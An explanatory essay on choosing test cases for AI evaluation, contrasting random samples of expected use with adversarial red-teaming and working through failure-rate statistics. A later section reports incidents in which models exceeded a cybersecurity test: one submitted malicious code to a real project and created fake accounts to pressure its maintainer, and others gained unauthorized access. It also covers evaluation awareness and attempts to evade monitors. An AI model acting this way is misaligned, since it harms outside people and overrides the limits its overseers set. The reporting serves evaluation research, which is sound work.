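# Random or adversarial test cases in AI evaluation

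## What it means to choose a test case

In an AI evaluation, a tester runs a model on a set of inputs, judges the outputs, and uses the results to infer how the model will behave when people use it. Evaluation sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). The tester therefore has to choose which inputs will represent the rest. They can draw inputs at random from expected use, take some from each of several groups, or look for inputs that make the model fail. Software engineers have debated these methods since the 1980s and supplied most of the vocabulary.

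### Inputs, failures and graders

An input is whatever the system receives before it produces the output being judged. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) describes a simple model in which a program takes one value, computes one result and stops. A test case in this model is a single input value. A chatbot fits the model less neatly because its reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. For interactive programs, the paper treats a whole sequence of entries, starting from a clean state, as a single input, and the same approach works for conversations.

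Testers still have to decide how much of an interaction counts as one test case, and the failure rate depends on that choice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keep a real ChatGPT conversation up to some user message and have a new model write only the next reply. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, suggests that for a customer-support assistant the unit might be an entire billing dispute, from the first request until the assistant answers it, passes it to a human or loses the customer. Failures would then be counted per dispute rather than per reply.

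A failure is an output that does not meet the requirements. For Frankl and colleagues, the requirements are a formal specification, which lists the allowed outputs for each input. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so testers describe the behaviour they do not want and choose a grader. The grader, which software testers call an oracle, is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The pass rate is the share of test cases on which the system did not fail.

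Williams and colleagues used another language model as the grader, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. Human experts are not a perfect standard either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated replies to users in mental distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Zhao notes that an awkward phrase should not count as much as materially incorrect advice, so a yes-or-no grader needs a rule for how serious a flaw must be to count as a failure.

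### Why failure on one input is a probability

Frankl and colleagues assume that a program always returns the same result for the same input, so that every input either fails or succeeds. This assumption doesn't hold for language models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally draw each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another.

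Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always takes the most probable token, does not always make its output repeatable. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Once the engineers had fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

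Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. A tester can estimate it by running the prompt many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues found many prompts whose elicitation probability for harmful output was below 1% but not zero, including prompts that the model usually refused. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the model will pass on the same prompt again. If the model fails on a prompt 40% of the time, it has a 60% chance of passing one run and about an 8% chance of passing five independent runs in a row.

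Overall scores don't show this kind of variation. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions produced results that varied less between runs of the same question but more between different questions. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports a related effect in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage in steps. Two configurations of such a model can reach nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

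### The operational profile and the failure rate

How often a system fails in use depends on what people ask of it. The operational profile, written Q, is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in use, where Q(x) is the probability of input x. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, developed a systematic way of working out such profiles at AT&T Bell Labs. In a telephone service example from Musa (1999), an answered voice call with no pager has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, a fax call has 0.15, and the remaining operations bring the total to 1.

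The known profiles for chatbots are coarser. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. No one can assign a probability to every possible conversation, and Frankl and colleagues concede that a profile of every input is often impossible to obtain even for ordinary programs. Testers therefore use approximations, usually broad categories or a sample of past traffic. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Academies, 1999) describes another option, a map of the states a user can be in, with a probability for each step from one state to the next.

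Let p(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. The failure rate is then

failure rate = Σₓ Q(x) · p(x)

A system's overall probability of failure is the sum, over every input x, of the probability that x arrives multiplied by p(x), the probability that the system fails on x. Frankl et al. and Zhao give versions of this sum for deterministic software, where p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the sum is the total probability of the failing inputs. For a language model, p(x) can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

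No term in the formula depends on the model alone, so changing Q can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 84% right answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 62%.

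### Three ways of choosing

In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, so an input's chance of selection equals its chance of occurring in use. The failures that users would meet most often therefore tend to appear first. Williams and colleagues do this by sampling user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. Testers without private traffic can use public conversations. OpenAI tried this with a random subset of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and cautioned that older chats may not reveal the failures that current users encounter. Real conversations also give the model few signs that it is being tested. Recognizing a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may change how a model behaves.

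In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and tests some inputs from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that the groups can follow the specification, the structure of the code or a programmer's worries. For a chatbot, they might be languages or topics. Ideally, the inputs in a group all succeed or all fail, so that one test shows how the whole group behaves, but testers cannot count on finding such groups. Hamlet and Taylor's example is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. Even if it labels one equilateral triangle correctly, it may mislabel another. Because a rare group can receive as many tests as a common one, the plain pass rate does not reflect use. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each result by the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability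 in the test.

In adversarial testing, people or programs choose inputs because they expect the system to fail on them. The software literature calls the wider practice debug testing, which also includes stress tests and tests at the boundary values of a program's inputs. The usual form with language models is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user might. Jones and colleagues had one language model write queries meant to extract recipes for dangerous chemicals from another, with up to 100,000 queries from a single instruction. OpenAI keeps a stock of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. A successful attack often reveals a failure region, which is a set of failing inputs that a single repair would fix. The detection rate is the probability that one test, chosen by a given method, hits a given failure region. In operational testing, this rate equals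 the region's share of actual use, and adversarial testers try to raise it.

The word "random" needs some care because a random draw is always from some particular distribution. Frankl and colleagues remark that many authors take random testing to mean uniform random testing, in which every possible input is equally likely. This would be close to useless for a language model, since nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish that nobody would type. Sampling uniformly from a log of past conversations is different, because common requests fill more of the log and so appear more often in the sample. From here on, "random testing" means operational testing unless the word "uniform" is included.

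Test cases can also be drawn from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the listed questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the list is only a selection from that universe. Neither figure gives the success rate in actual use unless the questions match what users ask, in roughly the same proportions.

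### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day and that one in a thousand belongs to a failure pocket, a small group of inputs on which the failure rate is far above average. The rest are ordinary conversations, on which the assistant rarely fails.

| | Conversations a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99.9%) | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
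| Failure pocket (0.1%) | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.14% | 1,399 |

The formula gives a failure rate of 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.001399. The overall pass rate is high, at about 99.86%, but the pocket accounts for 29% of all failures and only a thousandth of the traffic. A user inside the pocket is 400 times as likely to encounter a failure as one outside it.

If a tester draws 2,000 conversations at random, the sample will contain two from the pocket on average, and there is a 14% chance that it will contain none. Each draw has a 0.04% chance of showing a pocket failure (0.001 × 0.4), so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰⁰, or 55%. Even then, the tester would probably see only one pocket failure alongside about two ordinary failures, and would have no way to tell that it was a sign of a larger problem.

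The 40% failure rate could arise in two ways. The assistant might fail four times in ten on every pocket conversation, or it might always fail on 40% of them and never on the others. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running each conversation more than once.

These numbers are also based on a perfect grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one in every thousand good conversations would add about 1,000 false alarms a day to the 1,399 real failures. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

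Real groups of sensitive conversations can be smaller than the hypothetical one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These estimates measure the size of each group, not how often the model fails within it.

### Two purposes of testing

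People test to find failures so they can repair them, and to estimate how often failures will occur. Hamlet and Taylor call these aims "seeking failure" and "seeking confidence", and warn that tests for one may have little in common with tests for the other. Zhao compares the two aims to driving practice and the driving examination. An instructor has the learner repeat the manoeuvres they do badly, while an examiner wants evidence of how the learner will drive on ordinary roads.

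In the invented example, the two purposes call for different tests. A tester who already suspected the pocket and spent all 2,000 tests on it would see about 800 failures, plenty to guide a repair. The pass rate would be 60%, and anyone who took that for the pass rate in use would overstate the failure rate by a factor of nearly 300. The random sample would give the right overall rate on average, and a confidence interval could express its margin of error, but it would have a 45% chance of showing no pocket failures.

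OpenAI's automated graders scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The comparison shows a large improvement on hard cases, but not how often users got a bad reply from either version.

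Testers choose cases either to find failures they can repair, which requires a high detection rate, or to estimate how often a system fails, which requires a sample with a known relation to use. Both purposes matter when Frankl and colleagues compare testing methods by delivered reliability, meaning how seldom a system fails in use after testers have repaired the failures they found. By that measure, a method that finds many failures can do worse than one that finds a few common ones. Supporters of random and adversarial testing disagree about how well adversarial testing finds failures to repair, how well random testing estimates failure rates, and how far each method can serve the other purpose.

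## The case for random samples of expected use

Every user wants to know how often a system will fail when they use it. Pollsters and factory inspectors answer similar questions by drawing a random sample, counting, and working out how far the count could be off. Supporters of operational testing want software testers to do the same.

### A sample in place of a search

Musa and Ackerman (1989) begin *Quantifying Software Validation* by pointing out that any nontrivial program has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, and that a single bit may separate an input that works from one that fails. A software tester therefore cannot assume that a program will work on one input because it worked on a similar one, the way an engineer can assume a bridge that has held ten tonnes will hold five.

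Musa and Ackerman propose to "sidestep these imponderables by using statistics". Testers define failure, specify the operational profile and set a target. They choose test cases in proportion to the profile and stop when the results support the target with the confidence they want. With Musa's telephone profile, 1,000 tests would include about 180 answered voice calls and 150 fax calls. The result is a claim about future use, such as that a program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without a failure.

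The Cleanroom school, which Harlan Mills and his colleagues founded at IBM in the 1980s, built a development process around this idea. Programmers checked their code by mathematical reasoning and did not run it. A separate team then ran it on a random sample of expected use and certified its reliability from the times between failures. Testing was mainly a way to measure quality, which the programmers were supposed to have achieved already.

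Hamlet and Taylor argue that confidence in a program's daily performance "can be gained only by testing that mimics" typical use. A tester who hunts for failures and repairs each one will eventually have a set of tests that all pass. Those passes are weak evidence, because the tester chose the tests to expose faults that are now gone. Yet teams often release their software at this point.

Even so, Hamlet and Taylor called random testing a theoretical ideal and recommended it in practice only in special cases. For example, 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs requires about 4.6 million tests without a failure, and someone has to judge every output. They considered testing on that scale impractical without an automatic grader, which few programs had in 1990. Language models now do much of this grading, although they make mistakes.

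Zhao applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that they are still software, so reliability means the same as for other software, even though profiles, failures and graders are harder to define. The aim is to learn how often a specified group of users will encounter a specified kind of failure, rather than how good the model is in general.

### The estimate and its margin of error

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile Q and runs each one once. Every test then has the same probability of failing, which is the failure rate. Call it θ. The share of failures in the sample equals θ on average, whatever the size of the sample, so statisticians call it an unbiased estimate. Its standard error, which measures how far a typical sample falls from θ, is

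standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The invented assistant in the previous section had a failure rate of about 0.14%, so a random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about three failures. If a tester finds three, the estimated failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. The usual approximation for a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.02% to 0.32%. A failure rate cannot be negative, so this approximation is unsuitable when there are so few failures.

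The exact binomial interval avoids the problem. Its upper end, 0.44%, is the failure rate at which 2,000 tests would have only a 2.5% chance of producing three failures or fewer. Its lower end, 0.03%, is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of producing three or more. If testers repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

For an assistant that handles a million conversations a day, this interval means about 310 to 4,380 failures a day. More tests would narrow the interval. With 300 failures in 200,000 tests, the estimate would still be 0.15%, but the interval would run from 0.13% to 0.17%.

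The calculation uses only the number of tests and the number of failures, so the tester does not need to know how many inputs are possible, why the system fails, or where the failures lie. The interval is equally valid whether the failures are scattered or all come from one failure pocket. An adversarial tester needs some idea of where a model is weak, and if that idea is wrong, the tester can miss a whole class of failures.

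The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance, because testing until the results look good gives an interval that is too favourable. Musa and Ackerman offer a chart for testers who want to stop early, with limits that allow for repeated looks at the data. In their example, the target is 0.1 failures per hour of processor time. The first two failures, at 8 and 16 hours, are not enough to accept or reject the software. The third does not come until hour 62, and the tester then accepts the software.

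Musa and Ackerman also describe two cases in which companies compared predictions with failures in the field. At AT&T, Dennis Christenson used 13 weeks of problem reports from customers' trial use of new telephone-switching software to predict its later failures. His prediction was at most 13% too high for one release after two years, and 5% too high for the next after one year.

Hewlett-Packard's engineers tested a computer terminal much harder than customers would use it, trying to make it fail. The failure rate in testing was 47,805 times the rate in the field, a factor the company could work out only after the terminal had been on sale for nine months. Applying the factor to a second terminal gave a predicted failure rate of 1.41% a year, and the observed rate was 1.58%. Demanding tests can therefore predict field failures if the conversion factor is already known from a similar product,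 whereas a random sample of real use doesn't need a conversion factor.

### Common failures come first

If a kind of failure occurs in a share q of uses, n random tests have a probability of 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ of finding it at least once. With 2,000 tests, this probability is 86% for a failure that occurs in one use in a thousand and 0.2% for one that occurs in one use in a million. Random testing therefore tends to find the failures users would meet most often before it finds rarer ones.

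This order matters most when some faults cause failures far more often than others. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. As Zhao relates it, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Such faults come to light because many customers run the same product. Across 5,000 installations, each would cause a failure about once a year.

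In Zhao's example, removing 100 of these "5,000-year" faults would lower the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2, ten times as much. The number of faults a team has found or repaired is therefore a poor measure of reliability, and a program with many faults can be more reliable than one with few.

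Rare faults can still be the most harmful. Musa and Ackerman therefore sort failures into classes by severity and measure a separate rate for each. The method works the same way within each class, but the worst failures may be so rare that a sample of practical size contains none.

### What a benchmark score is a sample of

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions.

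If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 160 out of 200 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because another run would produce the same score. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 85%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

Real models also vary from run to run. If a tester runs each of m questions k times, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

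variance = B/m + W/(m · k)

Here B measures how much the success probability differs between questions, and W measures how much results vary between runs of the same question. Extra runs per question reduce only the W term. A tester with a fixed number of runs therefore learns more about generalized accuracy from new questions than from repeating old ones. The same holds for random samples of use, where one run per input is the most efficient choice.

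The first term disappears for benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. The common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, includes both sources of variation. According to NIST, it gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider universe of questions. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. This further narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

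The wider universe of possible questions is hypothetical. Nobody listed them all and drew some at random, and the question writers may not know what kind of sample they produced. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for the models. Zhao places benchmarks of deliberately hard tasks closer to debug testing than to acceptance testing, which is done to decide whether a system is reliable enough to use.

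### From a failure rate to failure-free use

A failure rate gives the chance that a model fails its next task, but someone who relies on the model for a week may care more about the chance that it completes 20 tasks without a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated operational profile. If the success rate s were known and the tasks were independent, this probability for n tasks would be sⁿ.

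Their method, HIP-LLM, allows for uncertainty about s. They divide tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. For each subdomain they combine the test results with a prior, a probability distribution based on what an assessor believed about the success rate before testing. Results in one subdomain also inform the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps where data are scarce.

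They then average the success rates, weighted by the operational profile, and raise the average to the power n. They do this across the whole range of plausible success rates to get an expected reliability. They repeat the calculation with many priors and report the highest and lowest results, because assessors may be unsure which prior to use.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no data on real use when they tried the method, so they simulated a usage profile from four benchmarks, two on coding and two on reading comprehension. They weighted each benchmark by its number of questions, which made reading comprehension 85% of the simulated use. They acknowledge that such a profile is not suitable for real deployments.

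Under these weights, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, have average raw scores of about 81% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have about a 35% chance of completing five tasks in a row, and GPT-4o about 15%. The paper gives all four models in the trial an expected reliability of 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's scores. The trial is better evidence of how the calculation works than of how reliable these models were.

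### Users differ

One objection to operational testing is that no single profile fits all users. This matters more when a model's success rate varies widely between kinds of tasks. GPT-4o's overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of two kinds of reading questions, as the previous section showed. Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on those two kinds, so raising the share of the harder kind from 10% to 90% lowers its average only from about 89% to 85%. Moving a share of use from one group of tasks to another changes the overall failure rate by that share times the difference between the two groups' failure rates.

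Users can also ask for the same thing in different words. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of prompts, not their meaning, changed the accuracy of the open model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A profile that lists only topics and their frequencies would miss variation in how users word their requests. A random sample of real requests includes it because the requests are in the users' own words.

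Zhao accepts that reliability differs by user and concludes that testers should name the population each claim covers. An average over all users correctly gives the total number of failures a company should expect, but it may not describe any particular user well. To make a claim about Spanish-speaking customers, a tester needs a sample of their requests. If the profile is uncertain, the tester can calculate the failure rate for each of several plausible profiles and report the range of rates.

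This answers the objection in principle, but making twenty separate claims, each as precise as the original, takes about twenty times as many tests. A single random sample can contain too few conversations from a small group to estimate that group's failure rate, as in the invented example.

### Test results may be correlated

The binomial interval also requires independent results, and successive replies in a conversation are rarely independent. If a model misunderstands a customer's first message, its next five replies may all be wrong. Zhao warns that 2,000 correlated results can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

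A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much less. If a tester grades m replies from each conversation, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two replies in the same conversation, then

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

If a sample has 2,000 replies, ten from each of 200 conversations, and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.5, the effective sample size is about 364. The estimated failure rate is still right on average, but the true margin of error is more than twice what the binomial formula gives.

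Testers can largely avoid this problem through how they sample. They can treat a whole conversation as one test case, or grade one randomly chosen reply from each. If they draw 2,000 conversations at random from a log of many millions, few will come from the same user. Where some grouping is unavoidable, they can use intervals that allow for it.

Correlation is harder to avoid in predictions about long runs of tasks. Suppose a model always succeeds for half of its users and succeeds on 80% of tasks for the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, so the formula sⁿ gives a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. The actual chance is 100% for the first half and 11% for the second, which averages to 55%.

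Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit HIP-LLM to tasks that each start in a fresh session. To see what happens when a model remembers earlier questions, they also asked one 300 reading questions in a single conversation. They then represented the effect of memory by raising the success rate on those questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and found that their overall estimates shifted smoothly. This tests how the estimates respond to a different average success rate, but not how much information is lost when results are correlated.

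### The claim that a random sample supports

With three failures in 2,000 tests, a tester who wants only an upper limit on the failure rate can put it at 0.39% with 95% confidence. The full claim would be that this version of the assistant fails, as judged by this grader, in less than 0.39% of conversations when requests follow this operational profile. The tester could accept the assistant if the failure rate had to be below 0.5%, but not if it had to be below 0.3%, even though the observed rate is only 0.15%. Similarly, in Zhao's example of a billing assistant, the estimated rate of 1.8% is below the limit of 2.5%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance.

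The claim assumes that the sample comes from the profile of expected use, that the results are independent or the interval allows for correlation, and that the grader's errors are small or well measured. A larger sample does not correct for a false assumption. If a grader misses half of all failures, a million tests will give a very precise estimate of half the true failure rate.

The system and its use also have to stay the same. For Zhao, the system includes the model's weights, the system prompt, filters and document retrieval, and a change to any of them may require a new assessment. Past traffic may also differ from future traffic, which is a problem for OpenAI's deployment simulation because it uses old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. For agents that carry out long tasks with tools, a test case may have to be a whole task, including its side effects and the state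 of the systems the agent works on.

The claim does not apply to deliberate attacks. Attackers choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so someone who has learned how to cause a failure may be able to cause it every time, even if it occurs only once in a million ordinary conversations.

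## The case for letting adversaries choose

A tester learns from a random sample how often a system fails in ordinary use. Supporters of adversarial testing want to know how it can fail, including in ways that ordinary users almost never come across.

### One failure shows that it can happen

Suppose an assistant reveals one customer's address to another, and does it again when a tester repeats the conversation. The tester now knows that the assistant can do this, whereas a thousand conversations without a leak could never have shown that it can't, because it might still have leaked an address in the next one.

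Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a result is if the model can produce a harmful output than if it cannot. For a failure that a tester has reproduced, Kaur puts the ratio at 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that isn't real. If ε is 1%, the finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 100. This is an upper limit because it assumes the search would find any failure that exists. For a rare failure, a clean result has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds, since a model capable of the failure would probably pass too.

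A single failure is much weaker evidence about how often a model fails. In one of Kaur's examples, a tester runs 520 prompts to decide whether a model's rate of harmful output is 0.1% or 0.05%. Finding exactly one harmful output multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% by only 1.54.

### Some disasters are too rare to sample

Hamlet and Taylor doubted that partition testing could give confidence in a program, but they called it "the only way to attack" catastrophic failures. Such failures may be so rare that people discover them in use, when it is too late. A tester can instead build a group of inputs around the feared event. One way is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and then test those combinations.

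A random sample would probably need millions of graded tests to include a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Some serious failures of language models are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found nothing else as serious. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have had less than a 0.1% chance of including any of the four.

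Anthropic found the first three incidents by looking where they were likely. It started with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Incidents were about 2,500 times as common there as in the larger collection. But this search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only later, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

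### Testers can study a failure they have found

Once testers find a failure, they can change one thing at a time to see what makes a difference. Hamlet and Taylor thought a group of inputs that nearly all fail had "immense value in debugging", because it helps programmers locate the fault and decide what to do about it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. The test exposed a failure AISI had not been looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the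 maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

A single transcript does not show whether the model would do the same again, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers made such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

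In the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test whether better information would have stopped the attack, the researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. But when asked directly, it usually said after about four edits that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A tester who had only asked the model about its intentions would have misjudged its behaviour.

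The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, an elicitation probability of 12% with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%. The estimate applies to one starting point, which they chose because the model had already failed there.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. They counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and read the models' written reasoning to see why models had stopped short in other runs.

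| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
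| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. A pass rate alone would not show this difference.

These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in use, because every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the model in a situation much like the one that led to the incident. Evaluation awareness also makes the models harder to compare. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models behaved better or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

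Finding a failure does not always reveal its cause. Mythos 5 showed a similar bias in its reasoning in one of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. Anthropic searched its training process and could not identify a single cause, though it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time. Whether fixing the failures that are found makes a system much more reliable is a separate question.

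### Hostile users change the profile

Once a weakness becomes known, people who want to exploit it send more of the inputs that trigger it, so those inputs make up a larger share of what the system receives.

Suppose that word gets around about the invented assistant's failure pocket, where 40% of conversations fail, and that the pocket grows from 0.1% to 5% of traffic. With ordinary conversations still failing 0.1% of the time, the new failure rate is

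0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02095

The overall rate has risen from 0.14% to about 2.1%, although the model hasn't changed. At a million conversations a day, there are now 20,950 daily failures instead of 1,399, and more than 95% of them come from the pocket. A tester who had concluded from a random sample that the failure rate was below 0.39% would have been right about the old profile, but the new rate is over five times that limit.

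Attackers may also do better than 40%. If some of the pocket's inputs always fail, attackers can keep using those, and the overall failure rate becomes 5.1%. If instead every input fails 40% of the time, an attacker who tries five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 tries. A low failure rate among ordinary users therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one success.

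This argument applies only where someone would gain from the failure. Users have no reason to trick an assistant into giving them the wrong opening hours, and people who turn to a chatbot in distress are not attacking it. The size of the shift is also hard to predict. Adversarial testers can find the pocket without learning whether it will grow to 5% of traffic or stay at 0.1%.

### How testers search

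The oldest form of adversarial testing for language models is the human red team, whose members change their approach based on the model's replies. They can notice kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list, but they can read only a limited number of conversations. Red teams also test the systems around a model. For example, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes early lessons from attempts to get past the monitors that AI companies use on their own models.

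Automated search replaces some or all of the people with programs. For example, Jones and colleagues had one model write queries for another. The AISI researchers used Petri, a tool in which Opus 5 ran the 100 simulated challenges. Anthropic (2026) used simulations to look for serious misbehaviour by models from six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Programs can try far more inputs than people can, but they still depend on a grader that can recognise failures.

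Bounties pay outsiders to contribute. In November 2024, AISI offered one for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A bounty draws on ideas from more people than a single team has, but the number of failures it finds depends partly on the prize and on who enters.

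Testers can also build a benchmark from questions that models got wrong, as with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When they released the exam in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The score was low partly because the questions were difficult and partly because the organisers had removed those that models could answer.

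### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's contest accompanied a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) first collected social-media posts showing leading models making elementary mistakes. They used these and other sources to list basic skills, then wrote new questions for each. In one question, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

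To qualify, a question had to test a single skill and be easy to explain and solve without expert knowledge. A wrong answer from a leading model also had to look absurd, a criterion the researchers call "shock value". At least one of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

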